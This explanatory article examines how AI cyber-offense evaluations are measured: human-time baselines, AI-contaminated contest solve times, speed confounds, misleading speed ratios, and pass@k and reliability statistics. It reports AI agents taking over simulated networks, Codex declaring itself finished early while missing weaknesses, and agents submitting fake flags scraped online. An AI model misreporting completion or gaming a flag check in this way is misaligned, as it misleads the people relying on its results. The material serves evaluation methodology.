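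*BRIDGE* predicts human times from how well AI models do on the tasks, to avoid a new human study for every benchmark. It uses the models' results to estimate a difficulty score for each task, then converts the scores to human times using tasks for which those times are known. The method assumes that tasks on which models do worse also take people longer, so its predictions can't be used to test that assumption.

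In a follow-up post, Peters and his colleague Jack Payne planned to pay a security professional to estimate task times, and to compare the estimates with first solve times where those existed. The project grew into Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, which published a study in 2026. The study covered 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*. It added two collections based on real software flaws, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. These tasks had no first solve times because they had not been used in a contest.

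Task times can be "calibrated" without a professional having completed and timed every task. On the Manifund grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, Peters puts the cost of the work at about $70,000, of which about $10,000 went to the expert participants. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $10,000 would pay for 100 hours, or about 20 minutes per task. Lyptus's times have a much firmer basis than the ones from 2025, but many of them must still be estimates.

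The change of method also makes the two studies hard to compare. In Peters's first study, the best models of mid-2025 could solve tasks with a human time of six minutes, while in the Lyptus study, the best models of early 2026 could solve tasks with a human time of about three hours. The models had improved, but the human times, the tasks and the limits on the agents had also changed.

### Why newer contest times are a weaker baseline

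A contest time is useful as a human baseline only if people did the work. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that an AI agent was the first to solve the ThreeKeys challenge in the 2025 contest that Palisade ran with Hack The Box, four minutes ahead of a human team. Anyone who took the first solve time as the human baseline would have been using an AI's time. The agents were openly entered as AI teams, so a careful tester could leave them out.

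It is much harder to remove the effect of AI from the solve times of teams that mix humans and AI. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a research brief published in August 2026, describes that year's contest for companies' security teams. AI agents had their own accounts in 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25, and those accounts submitted 4.2% of the flags. Deleting the accounts would not remove all the AI help, because a player who pastes a challenge into a chatbot and submits the answer from a personal account looks just like one who worked alone.

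The median solve in Hack The Box's contest came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after it in 2026. Hack The Box, which sells training for both people and AI agents, calls AI a leading cause of the change but says it can't isolate a single cause from the data, because the challenges, the teams and their preparation all changed too. A separate contest in 2025 allowed a more direct comparison, because teams with and without AI worked on the same challenges. The best teams with AI completed challenges three to four times as fast. If AI sped up the leading teams in other contests as much, their times would be far too short to use as a baseline for unaided experts.

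Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab found a sharper change in six years of records from PicoCTF, the student contest it runs (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, *Skill or Shortcut?*, 2026). The median first solve time for hard challenges fell from around 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. The share of participants who solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to over 18%. Every team ranked from 6th to 50th solved every hard challenge, which had never happened before.

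Kearns and colleagues date the start of the change to 2023, when participants began to solve more of the challenges within the first 24 hours. The evidence for that year is weaker, because the gaps between top teams and the rest followed the old pattern through 2024. The researchers consider AI the most likely main cause, although the platform can't detect which tools people use on their own computers. They reject easier challenges, leaked flags and an influx of stronger players as explanations. Leaks, for example, usually produce a late burst of solves by weaker teams, whereas the fast solves of 2026 began as soon as the contest opened.

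The case that the challenges hadn't become easier is less conclusive. It depends on the designers' judgement that they built the new challenges like the old ones, and no group without AI attempted both sets. But there is direct evidence that at least some players used AI agents. Several wrote to the organisers to complain that their agents had found fake flags online and submitted them.

Testers can't safely treat solve times from 2026 contests as human times, whatever the exact share of AI use. A hard PicoCTF challenge that would have been labeled 40 minutes in 2025 might now be labeled 5 minutes. An AI that solved it would appear to have done something much easier, so testers who kept updating their baselines from live contests would underestimate AI progress.

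Older contests have more reliable human times, but their solutions have been online for years and may be in a model's training data. Test builders who use contest tasks must therefore choose between a reliable human time and a task the model is unlikely to have seen. Paying experts to attempt new tasks avoids both problems, as long as the testers make sure the experts don't use AI either.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for AI?

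One advantage of human time as a unit is that it shows how much longer one task takes than another, whereas labels such as "practitioner" and "expert" only rank tasks by difficulty. It also lets testers place tasks from different collections on one scale, and a task's label stays the same when new models come out. AISI argues that timing people measures difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. Peters adds that policymakers can understand a statement about six-minute tasks without knowing anything about the benchmark.

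The main objection is that a task can be quick for a person and hard for an AI, or the reverse. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks that a skilled person could do in under 30 minutes, only 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard, which the paper attributes to the demands of reading a screen and interacting with it. Human time was still a rough guide, since 76.3% of the tasks that took people more than two hours were hard for agents. The percentages for the quick tasks are all exact ninths, which suggests that there were few of them. Security agents also mostly work with text commands instead of a screen, so the finding may not carry over to them.

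In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) also found that human time is a poor measure of how difficult short software tasks are for AI. METR's standard calculation assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time human time is multiplied by ten. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI barely changed between human times of 2 and 30 minutes, but rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. The increase in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much smaller than the increase from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although human time rises tenfold in both cases.

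AISI accepts that human time is an inexact predictor of what an AI will find hard, but uses it because it wants a measure of how much AI can do autonomously that it can track across models. This is reasonable for studying trends. Mismatches on individual tasks partly cancel out over a large collection, and an error that affects every task equally doesn't change the trend. For example, if all of AISI's human times were half as long as they should be, every model's result would also be half as long, but the rate of improvement would be the same.

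The answer is weaker if the errors differ between short and long tasks. If the times were accurate for short tasks but double the true value for long ones, progress would appear to speed up as models reached the long tasks, even if its true pace was steady. AISI's suite is open to this error because its longest tasks have the fewest timings.

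## What does a single fast solve show?

Suppose an AI agent submits the correct flag for a reverse-engineering task after nine minutes, and experts have needed three hours. If the solve is valid, meaning the agent didn't just find a leaked copy of the flag, it proves that this agent can solve this task under the test conditions, including the model version, the scaffold, the token budget and any human help. A single failure proves much less, because the same agent might succeed on its next attempt.

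A single solve doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time can produce the same result as one that always succeeds. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on the simulated company network The Last Ones in April 2026, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Depending on which attempt they saw, someone who saw only one might have thought the model could take over such a network whenever it tried, or that it couldn't do so at all. Even ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate.

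Nine minutes may not be the agent's typical time either. People tend to publicise fast solves, so publicised times are probably shorter than average.

Performance on other tasks is even harder to infer. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One of the two versions of ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers built, came second overall. But ARTEMIS missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into, because their browsers would not load the server's outdated page. In another comparison, reported by SC Media, an agent worked for an hour and made about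 500 tool calls without finding a weakness that gave a human analyst full access in about five minutes.

### What solve time depends on besides skill

A model can write faster without becoming more skilled. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a more expensive setting in which the same Claude model produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, with no difference in capability. In a 20-minute solve, for example, the model might spend 15 minutes writing and 5 minutes waiting for its commands to finish. At 2.5 times the speed, the writing would take 6 minutes and the whole solve 11, even though the agent would run the same commands and find the same flag.

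The 5 minutes of waiting depend on the testers' computers. A program that searches through millions of possible keys finishes sooner on a faster machine. A command that hangs can use up the rest of the attempt, so the documentation for AISI's Inspect software recommends a separate time limit for each command. Inspect's "working time" leaves out time in queues but includes the time that commands take to run, so it doesn't correct for slow hardware. With some model providers, it also includes time spent on failed requests that it would normally leave out, so two models' working times may differ partly because of how Inspect measured them.

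Running several processes at once shortens the elapsed time without reducing the work. When ARTEMIS finds something promising, it starts a helper agent to investigate while it continues searching. It ran up to eight helpers at a time, averaging 2.8. A single agent doing the same work in sequence would take longer without being any less skilled.

Hints from people can save an agent a lot of searching. Lin and colleagues picked four weaknesses that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the agent hints at five levels of detail, with up to two hours for each level. ARTEMIS found every weakness at least once. It found one, in an email server, with each of the three most detailed hints but with neither of the vaguer two. It found another with the most detailed hint and the third most detailed, but not with the second. ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each level, and more help is unlikely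 to have made that task harder, so the odd result probably reflects chance.

Human involvement can also slow an AI down. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Hack The Box found that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* found that novices wrote poorer prompts, which led to errors and failures. A solve time from a team that uses AI therefore depends on the people as well as the model.

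### Why successful attempts alone look too fast

An average of solve times leaves out failures, so it can make an agent look faster than it is. The table shows five invented attempts by one agent at one task, with a 60-minute limit.

| Attempt | Result | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | solved | 6 |
| 2 | cut off at the limit | 60 |
| 3 | solved | 18 |
| 4 | gave up | 30 |
| 5 | solved | 12 |

The three solves took 12 minutes on average. But the agent ran for 126 minutes in total across the five attempts, or 42 minutes per solve. A user who restarted the agent after every failure should expect to wait roughly 42 minutes for a flag, if the five attempts are typical.

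In a review of ways to measure AI agents, METR describes the same calculation for money, called "cost-of-pass", which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Here, the average attempt lasts 25.2 minutes and the success rate is 60%, so the result is 25.2 / 0.6 = 42 minutes.

The 25.2-minute average would be a poor measure of speed on its own, because it counts the 30 minutes before the agent gave up as though the agent had finished the task. If the agent had given up after 2 minutes instead, the average would have fallen to 19.6 minutes, although the agent would have solved nothing more.

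The median is more useful here. Testers can rank the failures as slower than every solve, which gives the order 6, 12, 18, failure, failure, and a median of 18 minutes. This works only when more than half the attempts succeed. METR similarly notes that the time or money needed to reach a given score is finite only if the agent can reach that score.

An attempt that the testers cut off might have succeeded later, unlike one in which the agent gave up. If attempt 2 would have reached the flag after 150 minutes, removing the limit would have raised the average solve time from 12 minutes to 46.5. With a 15-minute limit, only the 6-minute and 12-minute solves would have counted, so the average would have fallen to 9 minutes, but the success rate would also have fallen, from 60% to 40%.

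A single fast solve can make a weak model look faster than a strong one. *CAI*, the paper on an open framework for security agents, compares several models on 23 challenges and divides human time by AI time for the challenges each model solved. In binary exploitation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved four challenges and was 11 times as fast as people. A small model, Qwen2.5 14B, solved one and was 47 times as fast. Over all 23 challenges, Claude solved 19 and the small Qwen model solved 8. The small model has the better ratio in binary exploitation because the ratio leaves out the challenges it failed. A larger Qwen model also solved only one binary exploitation challenge, yet *CAI* treats its similar ratio as a sign of strength in that category.

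### RAND's test of Claude Code

Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, show how much can change between one test and the next. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run for AISI with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. They attempted three multi-step attack chains. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

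In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. The people had been allowed up to eight hours.

Most participants didn't finish the harder challenges within their eight-hour limit, so there is no typical human time from which to calculate how much faster Claude Code was. Claude Code also used newer models than the participants had, and it ran commands and read the results itself, while the participants had to act on a chatbot's advice. Half the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement,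 and the two studies can't show how much each one contributed.

At least one of Claude Code's times also understates how long the whole task takes, because the run did not start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved it time and money. The result is still relevant to real attacks, since an intruder might find a system that someone else has already partly broken into.

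Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise can now solve all the challenges if they can install Claude Code. Their prompts support this because they contained no meaningful security knowledge. But the researchers ran the agent themselves and occasionally had to step in when a process hung, so a test with novices would be stronger evidence. The finding that Claude Code can solve these challenges quickly and cheaply doesn't depend on whether novices can use it to do so.

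Among participants who completed a challenge in the earlier trial, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and more technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate among novices was also 18 percentage points higher with AI. If these extra finishers were mostly slow, they would have raised the AI group's average time, and the true speedup for novices would be greater than 2.2 times.

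### How CAI's speed ratio depends on the tasks

Alias Robotics, the company behind *CAI*, sells AI security tools. Its paper compares its agents with people on 54 challenges by adding up the times in each category. In reverse engineering, the totals are 418,789 seconds (almost five days) for people and 541 seconds (about nine minutes) for AI, a ratio of about 774. Over all categories, the totals are 1,278,068 seconds for people and 112,506 for AI, a ratio of about 11.

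Nearly all the human time in reverse engineering comes from one challenge, SpookyPass, which the paper lists as "very easy". The first person solved it after 417,540 seconds, while the AI took 19. Without SpookyPass, the totals are 1,249 seconds for people and 522 for the AI, and the ratio of human to AI time falls from 774 to 2.4.

An expert wouldn't need almost five days of work to solve a very easy puzzle like SpookyPass. The human times for Hack The Box challenges like this one are first solve times, and the most likely explanation is that the clock was running while hardly anyone was trying. Two forensics challenges suggest the same thing. Their first solve times are 199,320 and 199,260 seconds, both over two days and exactly one minute apart, perhaps because one person sat down and solved both. The human time for another forensics challenge is 10 seconds, barely enough to read the question,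 so the errors don't all favour the AI.

The paper gives individual times for 18 Hack The Box challenges, including SpookyPass. There are several reasonable ways to combine them.

| How the 18 challenges are combined | Human time divided by AI time |
|---|---|
| Total human time over total AI time | 346 |
| The same, without the three longest human times | 20 |
| Average of the 18 separate ratios | about 1,600 |
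| Median of the 18 separate ratios | 4.5 |

The paper reports the 346. The median is the best guide to a typical challenge on this list because a few extreme values barely affect it, but it still relies on first solve times.

The paper also covers 11 of Hack The Box's "machines", which are whole computers that a player breaks into in several stages. The AI took 97,414 seconds in total, about 1.7 times as long as the fastest people, who took 58,207. It was faster on only one machine. According to the paper, players compete much harder on machines than on single challenges, which makes machines a more realistic test.

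The overall ratio of 11 combines these two different groups. SpookyPass and the two slow forensics challenges account for 64% of the human time, while the machines account for 87% of the AI time. The ratio therefore mostly compares how long people took to get around to three puzzles with how long the AI spent on eleven machines. It would have been lower if the test had included more machines, or higher with a few more neglected puzzles.

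For each challenge, Alias Robotics used whichever combination of model and agent did best, which a user couldn't have known in advance. The agents worked mostly on their own in the Hack The Box tests but needed feedback from a person on some challenges.

The paper adds that AI could attack all the machines in parallel and finish within 6 hours, compared with 16 hours for the best human teams. But the 16 hours are the sum of the fastest times on 11 separate machines, and people can also work on different machines in parallel. The longest human time on any machine was 6 hours 16 minutes, and the longest AI time was 5 hours 56 minutes. If both sides worked in parallel, they would finish about 20 minutes apart.

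The problem also affects the paper's cost estimate, in which AI is 156 times cheaper than people ($109 against $17,218). Alias Robotics calculated the human cost by multiplying the recorded times by an hourly wage of $48.54. SpookyPass therefore accounts for about $5,600, nearly a third of the human total, though probably nobody worked on the puzzle for more than a small part of the recorded time.

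Alias Robotics repeats these totals in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) but gives more prominence to another number, describing CAI in the abstract as "operating 3,600× faster than humans". In the original paper, the figure was "up to" 3,600 times faster, and only "in specific tasks". The closest match among that paper's published times is a ratio of 3,558, for one of the two forensics challenges with a first solve time of more than two days. The general claim about AI's speed therefore seems to be based on a single fast solve of a very easy puzzle.

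### Agents that stop early

The university network that Lin and colleagues used had no flag to mark the end of the task, and nobody knew how many weaknesses it had, so each agent had to decide when it was done.

Some agents stopped early. OpenAI's programming agent Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, the agent developed for Cybench, stopped after just under two hours. The human professionals had up to ten hours and kept submitting findings throughout.

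Codex stopped early without finishing the job. Lin and colleagues scored the findings by difficulty and severity, and Codex's 38.6 points beat only two of the ten professionals, the best of whom scored 111.4. One version of ARTEMIS used the same model as Codex, GPT-5, but kept working for the full ten hours that counted and scored 53.2. The extra time can't account for all of its additional points, because ARTEMIS also organises its work differently. But Codex clearly missed weaknesses that the same model could find in a different agent.

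Ranking the agents by points per minute would have put Codex far ahead. It scored at least 1.9 points per minute, while the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS scored about 0.09. But an organisation assessing its network's security would learn more from ARTEMIS.

Working longer wasn't a reliable sign of skill either. Among the professionals, time spent actively typing didn't correlate with success. Some started an automated scan and came back later for the results, while others searched by hand as the scan ran.

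### Why speed is still worth reporting

Speed affects what an attack or a security test costs, because human experts charge for their time and an agent that runs for longer usually uses more tokens. The $20 that RAND spent on Claude Code is low enough that the price would stop very few people from attempting similar challenges.

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, and came seventh of the fifteen human and AI participants. The version that came second used a different set of models and cost $59 an hour.

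Cost comparisons may become more useful as AI improves. Several of the measures in METR's review are based on the point at which people start to outperform an agent, and some of them stop working if the agent is better at every level of spending. The ratio of human cost to AI cost for the same result still works in that case, so a benchmark on which models solve every task could still show whether they were becoming cheaper or faster.

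Speed also matters to defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that organisations built their procedures for fixing flaws and responding to intruders around the pace of human attackers. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it would hold even if the speed advantage were much smaller than 3,600-fold. Lin and colleagues call the speed and efficiency of many agents working at once the most critical added risk from autonomous AI, and criticise earlier comparisons with people for missing it.

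A defender would need to know more than the average solve time. If the five attempts in the earlier table were attacks on a real system whose defenders needed 15 minutes to respond, two of the five would succeed in time. An attacker who launched all five together would succeed after 6 minutes, so in this case the fastest solve would matter most. But five simultaneous attacks would be easier to notice than one. RAND's challenges had no defenders, which is why Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and fight back.

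## How many attempts does it take to know how reliable a system is?

Testers find out how often an agent succeeds by repeating the same task. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, or later version of the same model, which completed it in 6 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, the range with an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had completed that range.

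The success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, so on The Last Ones it was 30% for the first checkpoint and 60% for the later one. People may also want to know other things about a model that the success rate doesn't directly measure, for example whether the model would get in at least once if an attacker kept trying.

### At least once, or every time

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. All-k success, which many papers write as pass^k, is the probability that every one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent has the same chance p of success on every attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and all-k success is p^k. When k is 1, both equal the success rate.

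Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate the two measures from c successes in n attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and k can't be larger than n. The first formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) and the second from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents.

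Both formulas use every possible group of k attempts from the n. Ten attempts contain 120 groups of three. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint failed seven times, so 35 groups consist only of failures. The other 85 include at least one success, so pass@3 is 85/120, or about 0.71. Only one group consists of the three successes, so all-3 success is 1/120, or about 0.01. For the later checkpoint, 4 groups contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so its pass@3 is about 0.97 and its all-3 success is about 0.17.

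Using the observed success rate as p is simpler but biased. For the first checkpoint, it gives 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66 for pass@3 and 0.3³ = 0.03 for all-3 success. This method in effect lets the same attempt appear in a group two or three times, so groups of all failures or all successes come up too often. On average, this makes pass@k too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* explains, and all-k success too high, according to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a Microsoft paper by Milletarì and Kundu (2026).

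The standard formulas are correct on average over many evaluations, but a single estimate can be far off when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. Its estimated pass@8 is 100%, and its estimated all-8 success, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, is 2.2%. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, that chance would be 0.8^8, or about 17%. The estimate would have been 20% with nine successes and zero with seven, so ten attempts are too few to estimate all-8 success. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) also notes that the pass@k formula needs n to be reasonably large relative to k.

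### Attackers and users need different measures

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so the more relevant measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If the first checkpoint's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, an attacker would have a 96% chance of at least one complete takeover in nine attempts. If the second checkpoint's rate was 60%, the chance would be 97% in four attempts. The second checkpoint would save the attacker about five attempts, but a persistent attacker would probably succeed with either. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which is true in The Last Ones because it has no defenders. In a real network, somebody might notice the first attempt and fix the weakness before the second.

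Someone who relies on an agent needs it to succeed nearly every time, so all-k success is more informative. For example, a company might use an agent to check each new software release for security flaws. An agent that finds a serious flaw in one check out of three would be of little use, because nobody would know which checks to trust. This problem is less visible in CTF tasks because a program checks the flag, so an agent that gives a wrong answer can simply try again. *τ-bench* similarly distinguishes code that automatic tests can verify, for which pass@k is suitable, from work such as customer service, which requires consistency.

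A model that solves most tasks at least once may solve few of them every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated rate of success on all 20 attempts was only 17.60%. Even that is probably too high, because the paper calculated it by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task that the model solved 19 times out of 20 therefore counts as 0.95^20, or about 0.36, of a success instead of zero.

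A model's rank can also depend on which measure is used. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success rate (58.31%) but second by all-20 success (46.89%). If it had succeeded 58.31% of the time on every task, its all-20 success would have been about 0.002%, so it must have solved almost half of the tasks nearly every time and done much worse on the rest.

An average success rate can't show this difference. Suppose model A always solves half of the tasks in a benchmark and never solves the others, while model B has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both have an average success rate of 50%. Model A's pass@3 and all-3 success are also 50%, but model B's are 87.5% and 12.5%. Testers have to calculate pass@k or all-k success for each task and then average over the tasks, because putting the overall success rate into the formula would wrongly give model A the same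 results as model B.

One attempt per task can't distinguish the tasks a system solves reliably from those it solves only sometimes. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using a Sonnet model made five attempts at each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them all five times.

All-k success can also separate models after pass@k has reached its maximum. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy questions grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models all scored 100% when one success per family was enough, but their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed on all four versions. These questions aren't about hacking, but all-k success could separate strong models in the same way on a cyber benchmark where they all eventually find every flag.

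### What ten attempts can rule out

A confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Testers who calculate 95% intervals in many evaluations can expect about 95% of them to contain the true rate. For small samples, a common choice is the Wilson interval. With an observed rate p from n attempts, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

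(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. If the attempts are independent, putting the ends of each interval into the formulas for pass@3 and all-3 success gives intervals for those rates too.

| The Last Ones | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solves | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Success rate, with 95% interval | 30% (11–60%) | 60% (31–83%) |
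| Pass@3, with 95% interval | 71% (29–94%) | 97% (68–99.5%) |
| All-3 success, with 95% interval | 1% (0.1–22%) | 17% (3–58%) |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap, so the later one may not be better at The Last Ones at all. Overlap is only a rough test, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically clear. A more direct test is to calculate how likely the result would be if both checkpoints were equally good. In that case, the later one would get six or more of the nine successes about 18% of the time, so the counts are weak evidence of improvement on this range. The later checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower in some attempts, which the earlier one had failed to do, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

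If two checkpoints have true success rates of 30% and 60%, testers would need about 40 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Even if a system succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is still roughly 50% to 69%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many attempts.

Smaller differences in success counts are even weaker evidence that one model is more reliable than another. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI later gave the count as 3 of 10. The extra success raises the estimate of pass@3 from 0.53 to 0.71 and puts GPT-5.5 level with the first Mythos Preview checkpoint instead of behind it, but neither count would justify ranking the two models.

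A perfect record can also be misleading. An agent with a true success rate of 55% will succeed five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five successes in five attempts are still compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%, by the usual 95% standard. For n successes in n attempts, this one-sided lower bound is 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts, all successful | The true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|
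| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The same calculation applies to failures. An agent that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, which would be more than enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Testers therefore need many more than ten attempts to conclude that a model can't do a task.

AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardest range, are stronger than those on The Last Ones. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate there is probably at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts that finished. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If the agent had no part in the problem, it is reasonable to exclude that attempt, which gives a lower bound of 76% on GPT-6 Astra's success rate. Counting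 it as a failure would reduce the bound to 66%.

Repeated attempts also show whether a fast solve is typical. News coverage of Zero Energy emphasised an attempt that GPT-6.2 Astra finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest of 12 attempts is likely to be faster than the fastest of three, just as the first solve tends to come sooner in a large contest than in a small one. Adding attempts doesn't lower the median in this way.

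### When attempts aren't independent

The formulas for pass@k and all-k success, like the intervals, assume that attempts are independent, meaning that an agent's chance of success on one attempt doesn't depend on what happened in the others.

Leftover changes to the test environment break this assumption. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses both estimators only when earlier attempts leave the environment unchanged for later ones. RAND's test of Claude Code didn't fully meet this condition, because one model used another's progress. Testers can prevent such carryover by restoring the environment and erasing any notes the agent has kept before each attempt.

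Attempts can also fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose a fault in the testers' network makes an otherwise perfect agent fail on half of all days. The agent's success rate is 50%, but three attempts on the same day will either all succeed or all fail. Its pass@3 and all-3 success are therefore both 50%, whereas independent attempts would give 87.5% and 12.5%. Ten attempts in one day would produce either a perfect score or zero, and an interval calculated from either result would miss the true rate. Spreading the attempts over several days would help expose the fault.

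Some agents produce many candidate answers from one shared plan or search. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) tests such a method and acknowledges that candidates from a single search aren't independent, which may slightly bias its pass@k results. The paper says this isn't a large concern, partly because it used 200 candidates. That reason would be weaker for a test with only ten.

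A different mistake is to count parts of one attempt as separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises applying the pass@k formula to the test cases for a single piece of code. On a cyber range, the same mistake would be to treat 22 completed steps out of 32 as 22 successes in 32 attempts. The steps all belong to one attempt and depend on one another.

Readers can make a similar mistake by counting the same attempts twice. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) analyses five attempts per model on The Last Ones, reused from AISI's earlier work. If its findings agree with AISI's, that helps check the analysis but doesn't provide a second sample of the models' behaviour.

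### Few attempts and few tasks

Averages over many tasks are also uncertain because a benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks. Testers usually want to know how a model would do on a whole class of tasks, such as reverse-engineering tasks that take an expert a day. More attempts at the benchmark's tasks give a better estimate of the model's success rate on them, but no information about the tasks left out.

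Milletarì and Kundu express this as a formula. For m tasks with n attempts each, the variance of the average success rate is:

B/m + W/(m × n)

B is the variance in true success rates across tasks, and is large when the model finds some tasks easy and others hard. W is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, and is large when the model's results on the same task vary between attempts. Increasing m reduces both terms, but increasing n reduces only the second. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, is the square root of the total.

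Suppose a model's true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Then B is 1/12 and W is 1/6.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11.2 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 points |

With 20 tasks, going from 5 attempts per task to 100 reduces the error by only about one percentage point. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives a more accurate average than 2,000 attempts spread over 20 tasks. But calculating all-k success requires at least k attempts per task, so a tester interested in reliability also needs repeated attempts. Creating a new task also takes far more work than running another attempt.

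A common error is to treat every attempt as a new task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and got an average success rate of 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3.

AISI reported that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level CTF tasks, with five attempts per task. If the expert tier had eight tasks at the time, as it did in July 2026, there were 40 attempts. The standard error would be about 7 points if the model had the same chance of success on each task, but about 16 points if it nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed the others. Which case is closer to the truth can't be determined from the 73% alone.

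AISI's longest tasks have the same problem. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. If those six were a random sample of such tasks, the result would still be compatible with a model that could solve only 61% of them. Repeating the same six tasks would not change this. The problem is worse for a cyber range, which is a single task. Twelve successes in twelve attempts on Zero Energy are good evidence that the model can solve that range reliably, but its success rate on another well-protected network could be much lower.

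If someone cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, B drops out of the calculation and more attempts can make the estimate as precise as they want. This could apply to a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a model does better than the old one on the same tasks, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants to know what the model could do to networks outside the test.

AISI has generally used 5 or 10 attempts per CTF task. In its April 2026 results for the two easier tiers, models up to Claude 4 Opus had 10 attempts per task and models from GPT-5 onwards had 5. Every model had 5 attempts at each of the harder tasks, with a much larger token budget. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models had 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens, but only 5 attempts with up to 100 million. Long attempts cost more, so testers tend to run the fewest attempts on the tests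 that most resemble a real attack.

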